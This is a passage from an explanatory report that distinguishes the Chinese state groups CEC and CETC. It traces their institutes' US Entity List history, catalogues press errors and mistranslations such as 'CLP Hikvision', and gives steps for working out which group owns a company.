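CETC's 11th and 29th institutes were also on the Entity List before August 2018, according to Wiggin and Dana's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security Updates Entity List with 44 Entities*.

The three 2001 listings are older than CETC, so an exporter who searched the original entries for "CETC" would have missed them. Commerce called the 54th institute the "54th Research Institute of China" and listed the 10th and 20th without numbers, as the Southwest Research Institute of Electronics Technology and the Xian Research Institute of Navigation Technology. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Entity List*, an annotated edition for exporters, adds the institutes' CETC names.

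At first the 54th institute could still buy most ordinary American products without a licence. These are classed as EAR99, meaning they are not on Commerce's control list. In September 2016 Commerce moved some encryption products into that category, which would have let the institute buy them. Commerce therefore extended the licence requirement for the institute and 11 other Chinese bodies to all goods under its export rules (*Revisions to the Entity List*, Federal Register, 2016).

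The largest addition came in August 2018, when the Commerce Department listed 44 Chinese bodies, 27 of them CETC institutes or their subordinate units. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities; and Modification of Entry on the Entity List* (2018), the department had reasonable cause to believe that the 13th and 55th institutes had illicitly acquired goods and technology for unauthorised military use. For the 14th and 38th, it cited only an unacceptable risk that American goods would end up in military use.

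The same notice lists Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering as a separate company and does not name its parent. One of the company's addresses, 589 West Zhongshan Road in Shijiazhuang, is also an address of the 54th institute. This strongly suggests that Hebei Far East is a CETC company, though a shared address does not prove ownership.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) lists Phytium with six other organisations, four of them national supercomputing centres. Commerce accused all seven of acquiring American goods for work that supports China's "military actors", its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Because of that "and/or", the notice does not establish which of these Phytium supported. Phytium's entry gives three other names for the company but does not mention CEC.

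A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

Neither parent appears to be on the Entity List, though the evidence for CEC is older. An April 2025 copy of CETC's record in OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists, shows the Pentagon and Treasury listings but no Entity List entry. For CEC, The Wire China's *Meet the Military Affiliates* (2020) found only four of the first 31 companies named by the Pentagon on the Entity List: Huawei, Hikvision, the computer maker Sugon and China General Nuclear Power. The Wisconsin Project's 2021 entry for CEC mentions only subsidiaries and affiliates as being on the Entity List. An exporter should still check the current list before a sale.

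### The rule on affiliates

In September 2025 Commerce issued a rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. In November 2025 it suspended the rule for one year as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force in December 2026.

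If it does take effect, it will cover companies that are majority-owned by Phytium, Hikvision or one of the listed institutes. It would not extend to parent companies, so Phytium's listing would not cover CEC, and an institute's would not cover CETC. Other companies in each group would be covered only if Commerce listed them or the parent.

Even listing CEC's parent would not automatically extend the restrictions to Great Wall, because CEC controls the computer maker with only about 40 percent of its shares and the rule requires at least 50 percent. CETC's stake in Hikvision is also below that threshold, but Hikvision has been on the Entity List in its own right since 2019.

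## Errors in reporting and companies that are hard to place

Most published errors about CEC and CETC are garbled names, wrong dates or mistakes about the reach of a US listing, and a careful reader can usually still tell which group the writer meant. Reports that mistake one group for the other seem to be rare. Some companies are hard to place because their names suggest the wrong group or because both groups own shares in them.

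### One group named as the other

In September 2020, the Australian broadcaster ABC clearly mixed up the two groups in a report on Zhenhua Data, a Shenzhen company that had compiled a database on 2.4 million people, including more than 35,000 Australians. The report, *Inside China's mass surveillance for secrets and scandal* (Probyn and Doran, 2020), tentatively traced the company to China Zhenhua Electronics Group, and from there to "China Electronic Information Industry Group (CETC)". The full name translates CEC's Chinese name, but the abbreviation is CETC's.

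Probyn and Doran also wrote that the owner had a partnership with the University of Technology Sydney. The university's partner was CETC, and the formal partnership dates from April 2015, according to the university's own review, UTS (2019). The story therefore linked the university to the database through the wrong Chinese group.

By most accounts China Zhenhua is a CEC company, so the full name was right and the other two details were wrong. It is less certain that Zhenhua Data belongs to China Zhenhua. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called Zhenhua Data a private company with no links to the government, according to Lokmat Times' *Zhenhua a private company, has no links to government*. The embassy had an obvious reason to deny a link, but ABC had reported the ownership only as a belief, so CEC is best described as Zhenhua Data's alleged owner.

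The easiest mix-ups to make would be naming CEC as Hikvision's owner or Microsoft's partner, or CETC as the owner of Phytium or Kylin. Brief searches found no published examples of these errors, though a longer search might.

### Garbled names and abbreviations

Some articles about Microsoft's Windows venture abbreviated CETC's name incorrectly. Fortune's *Microsoft Cozies Up to China With a Custom Version of Windows* (Leswing, December 2015) used "CETG", and The Verge's *Microsoft aims to supply Chinese government with customized Windows 10* used "CTEC". Both also gave the name China Electronics Technology Group, so they had the right company.

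"CETG" probably came from the initials of "China Electronics Technology Group", the name Microsoft used that month to introduce its partner, without an abbreviation. Microsoft (2015) used the usual abbreviation, "CETC", in its September announcement of the partnership. "CETC" also appeared on Fortune's own page, in the caption to a photograph of President Xi Jinping with technology executives, which lists one man from CETC and another from CEC.

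Leswing also credited CETC with a part in making Baidu the default search engine in Microsoft's Chinese browser. CIO's *Microsoft partners with Chinese state-owned defense conglomerate to promote, sell Windows 10* describes a deal between Microsoft and Baidu alone. (CIO had its own slip, a single "CETA" in an article that otherwise uses "CETC".)

The misspelling "CTEC" lasted longer. Warren's *Microsoft finalizes its custom version of Windows 10 for China* repeated it in The Verge in March 2017, and so did Shaikh's *Microsoft Finalizes Custom Version of Windows 10 to Meet Security Demands* on another technology site. Someone who searches only for "CETC" could miss all three articles.

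An error in the full name can be more misleading. Bushell-Embling (2017), in *UTS co-founds Australia–China research centre*, called the Sydney university's partner the "China Electronics Group Corporation (CETC)". Without "Technology", the name is closer to CEC's than to CETC's, and only the abbreviation in brackets identifies the company. Dropping "Group" instead, as UTS did with "China Electronics Technology Corporation", causes much less confusion.

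### "CLP Hikvision" and "China Electric Division"

Some English names for CETC and its companies appear to be machine translations. *Hikvision PRC Government Owner CETHIK* (2017), from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, gives the name of Hikvision's parent, CETHIK, as "CLP Hikvision Group Limited". CLP is a Hong Kong electricity utility with no part in Hikvision. But its Chinese name and CETHIK's both begin with 中电, so a program that translates 中电 as "CLP" will turn 中电海康 (CETHIK) into "CLP Hikvision".

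IPVM took the name from CETHIK's website and did not say who or what had translated it. It was probably software, judging by a comment that IPVM's John Honovich posted under the article. The comment quotes a description of a lighting company in the CETHIK group and gives the company's name as "Hangzhou Italian Bo", presumably because the character 意 can stand for Italy.

The same description gives CETC's full name and "China Electronics Branch" as the name people use for it. The short form should be 中国电科. Its last character, 科, is the first half of the word for "science and technology", but by itself it can also mean a section of an office. OpenSanctions lists "China Electric Division" as another name for CETC, almost certainly from the same four characters. An English reader could easily take CETC for a department of a larger company called China Electric.

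The mistranslation did not weaken IPVM's argument that CETHIK controls Hikvision. IPVM based that argument on company records, including 2016 revenue figures of 31.9 billion yuan for Hikvision and 33.9 billion for CETHIK. But the mistranslation could mislead an exporter checking sanctions. The Commerce Department added CETHIK to the Entity List in December 2021, according to an update below the article, and a search of the list for "CLP Hikvision" could miss the entry.

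### Hikvision's founding and other wrong dates

*Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*, a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project (Setiwaldi, 2023), says the 52nd institute "under" CETC founded Hikvision in November 2001. But CETC did not exist until March 2002, according to China Daily's directory.

The error is small if "under" only describes where the institute is now. It misleads readers if they conclude that CETC decided to create a camera company, because CETC inherited Hikvision along with the institute. A state laboratory still founded the company, so the correction doesn't support Hikvision's claim to be independent.

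Setiwaldi also writes that CETC was founded to create military uses for consumer technology. But CETC's laboratories already did military work before then, and technology has mostly moved from military to consumer uses.

In an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Qiongyi Chen writes that "a former engineer" of CETC established Hikvision, but CETC did not yet exist when Hikvision was founded in 2001. The article also identifies Hikvision's head, Chen Zongnian, as the Communist Party secretary of CETC. According to CSIS, he held that post at CETHIK, the holding company between CETC and Hikvision, so the article seems to name the wrong company. In December 2015, CIO described CETC as 15 years old, but it was 13.

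### A listed unit reported as a listed group

In December 2018 the International Campaign for Tibet, a rights group, wrote that Hikvision's parent company "was faced with a ban on importing critical US components". This probably referred to the US Commerce Department's decision that August to add a large group of CETC institutes and their subordinate units to the Entity List. Those entries did not cover the parent company, and they imposed a licence requirement, not a formal ban.

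*China and the U.S. Entity List* (Barboza, 2020) shows how much of CETC such a statement wrongly includes. Using data from WireScreen, a platform that maps company ownership, Barboza found at least 34 CETC institutes, companies and subsidiaries on the list and more than 330 affiliates that were not. About nine in ten of the units in that count were therefore unlisted, and American firms could legally export to them. CETC affiliates also had joint ventures with Cisco and with Rockwell Collins, an American maker of aircraft electronics.

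An unlisted affiliate may still be connected to a listed one. Some institutes on the list had set up their own companies, and Barboza noted that these could apparently still buy American goods. He found that CETC could use these companies to get around the restrictions, but found no evidence that it had.

Barboza's article dates the first listings of CETC affiliates to 2014. This is wrong, or at least imprecise, because the Commerce Department listed three institutes that are now part of CETC in 2001.

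### Companies whose names mislead

The Sixth Research Institute in Beijing belongs to CEC, although it is numbered like CETC's laboratories. The Pentagon's list of June 2026 includes it among CEC's subsidiaries. Chinese writers often call it 电子六所, roughly "Electronics Institute Six", which could describe an institute in either group. Its full name, 中国电子信息产业集团有限公司第六研究所, makes the owner clear because it is CEC's complete company name followed by "Sixth Research Institute".

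Companies change owners, so an old name is not evidence of who owns a company now. China Marine Information Electronics is on the Treasury's investment list, and its former names in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the Treasury's online search tool, include both "CEC CoreCast" and a China Shipbuilding name. The sequence of names suggests that the company left CEC for the shipbuilding group, but a search for "CEC" could still bring it up.

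A large shareholding can also be misleading. In July 2026 中电金投, CEC's investment company, bought 11,758 more shares in Dameng, a database company in Wuhan. The purchase was only about 0.01 percent of Dameng, but it brought the stake held by CEC's companies to exactly 25 percent and led to a long disclosure, 中电金投's *详式权益变动报告书* (2026). China Software, a publicly traded company that CEC controls, holds most of that stake, 18.91 percent of Dameng. A quarter of the shares doesn't by itself make Dameng a CEC company, because that depends on who else holds shares, who votes together and who can choose the board.

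### The share swap between CEC and CETC

On 9 November, apparently in 2025, companies from the two groups agreed to take small stakes in each other's publicly traded subsidiaries. According to Deep News' *Two Major State-Owned Enterprises Enter Strategic Cooperation*, CEC would transfer some of its shares in Shenzhen SED Industry to two CETC companies, which would transfer some of their shares in Taiji Computer to CEC's 中电金投.

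| | Shenzhen SED | Taiji Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling group | CEC | CETC |
| Its stake before the deal | 47.23% | 38.76% |
| Its stake after the deal | 44.22% | 34.11% |
| Stake for the other group | 3.01% | 4.64% |

Control would not change in either company. With 3 percent of the votes, CETC can't outvote CEC's 44 percent at Shenzhen SED, and CEC would be in much the same position at Taiji. Chinese takeover rules also treat a shareholder with more than 30 percent of the votes as having control, and CEC would stay above that line at Shenzhen SED, as would CETC at Taiji. CETC would be closer to the line, and another sale of about the same size would take it below 30 percent. It could still keep control even then if the other shareholders were small and scattered.

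The deal did not involve shares in either parent company, so it was not a step towards a merger. The stated aims were closer cooperation between the groups and support for China's digital economy. When Deep News reported the agreements, they still needed SASAC's approval and confirmation from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. The shareholder tables in SED's and Taiji's later reports would show whether the transfers went through, but each company stays in the same group either way.

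The Chinese prefixes show which group owns each of the two investment companies in the deal. CEC wholly owns 中电金投, and CETC wholly owns 中电科投资控股, according to OpenSanctions. The other CETC company in the deal is called China Electronics TaiJi (Group) in English, which sounds more like a CEC company.

### How to place a company

Three checks will place most companies.

1. **Find the full Chinese name.** An English name may be a mistranslation, and an abbreviation may be a reporter's invention. If the Chinese name contains the full name of CEC or CETC, that is strong evidence. If it has only 中电, or neither group's name, go on to the shareholders.
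2. **Follow the shareholders to the top.** A publicly traded company's annual report names its controlling shareholder (控股股东) and its actual controller (实际控制人). The controlling shareholder is often a holding company, so the actual controller is the one to look for. For other companies, China's public business register serves the same purpose. The registration code of the parent then settles any doubt about its name: CEC's ends in 249W, as in its OpenSanctions record, and CETC's in 498G.
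3. **Read the exact entry on the current US list.** Check whether it names the company itself, its parent or a sister company, and what that particular list restricts. Old copies can mislead. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Defense listed Hikvision beneath CETC, but since June 2026 Hikvision has had an entry of its own. USC, the University of Southern California, has published a copy of the Section 1260H list that includes the Pentagon's reasons.

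Deep News counted 16 publicly traded companies under CEC and 17 under CETC, so readers can place many companies by checking their annual reports. These reports can also help place companies that don't publish their own, such as Kylin Software.

Kylin's Chinese name, 麒麟软件有限公司, contains neither group's name. Its main shareholder is China Software, which holds 47.23 percent and lists Kylin among the companies it controls. China Software's controlling shareholder is 中国电子有限公司, a holding company with 27.07 percent, but the July 2026 disclosure names CEC as the actual controller, with 42.58 percent held directly and indirectly. Kylin is therefore a CEC company. The Pentagon's list names CEC but not Kylin Software, so a supplier should not describe Kylin as listed, though the ban on Pentagon contracts may still cover it.
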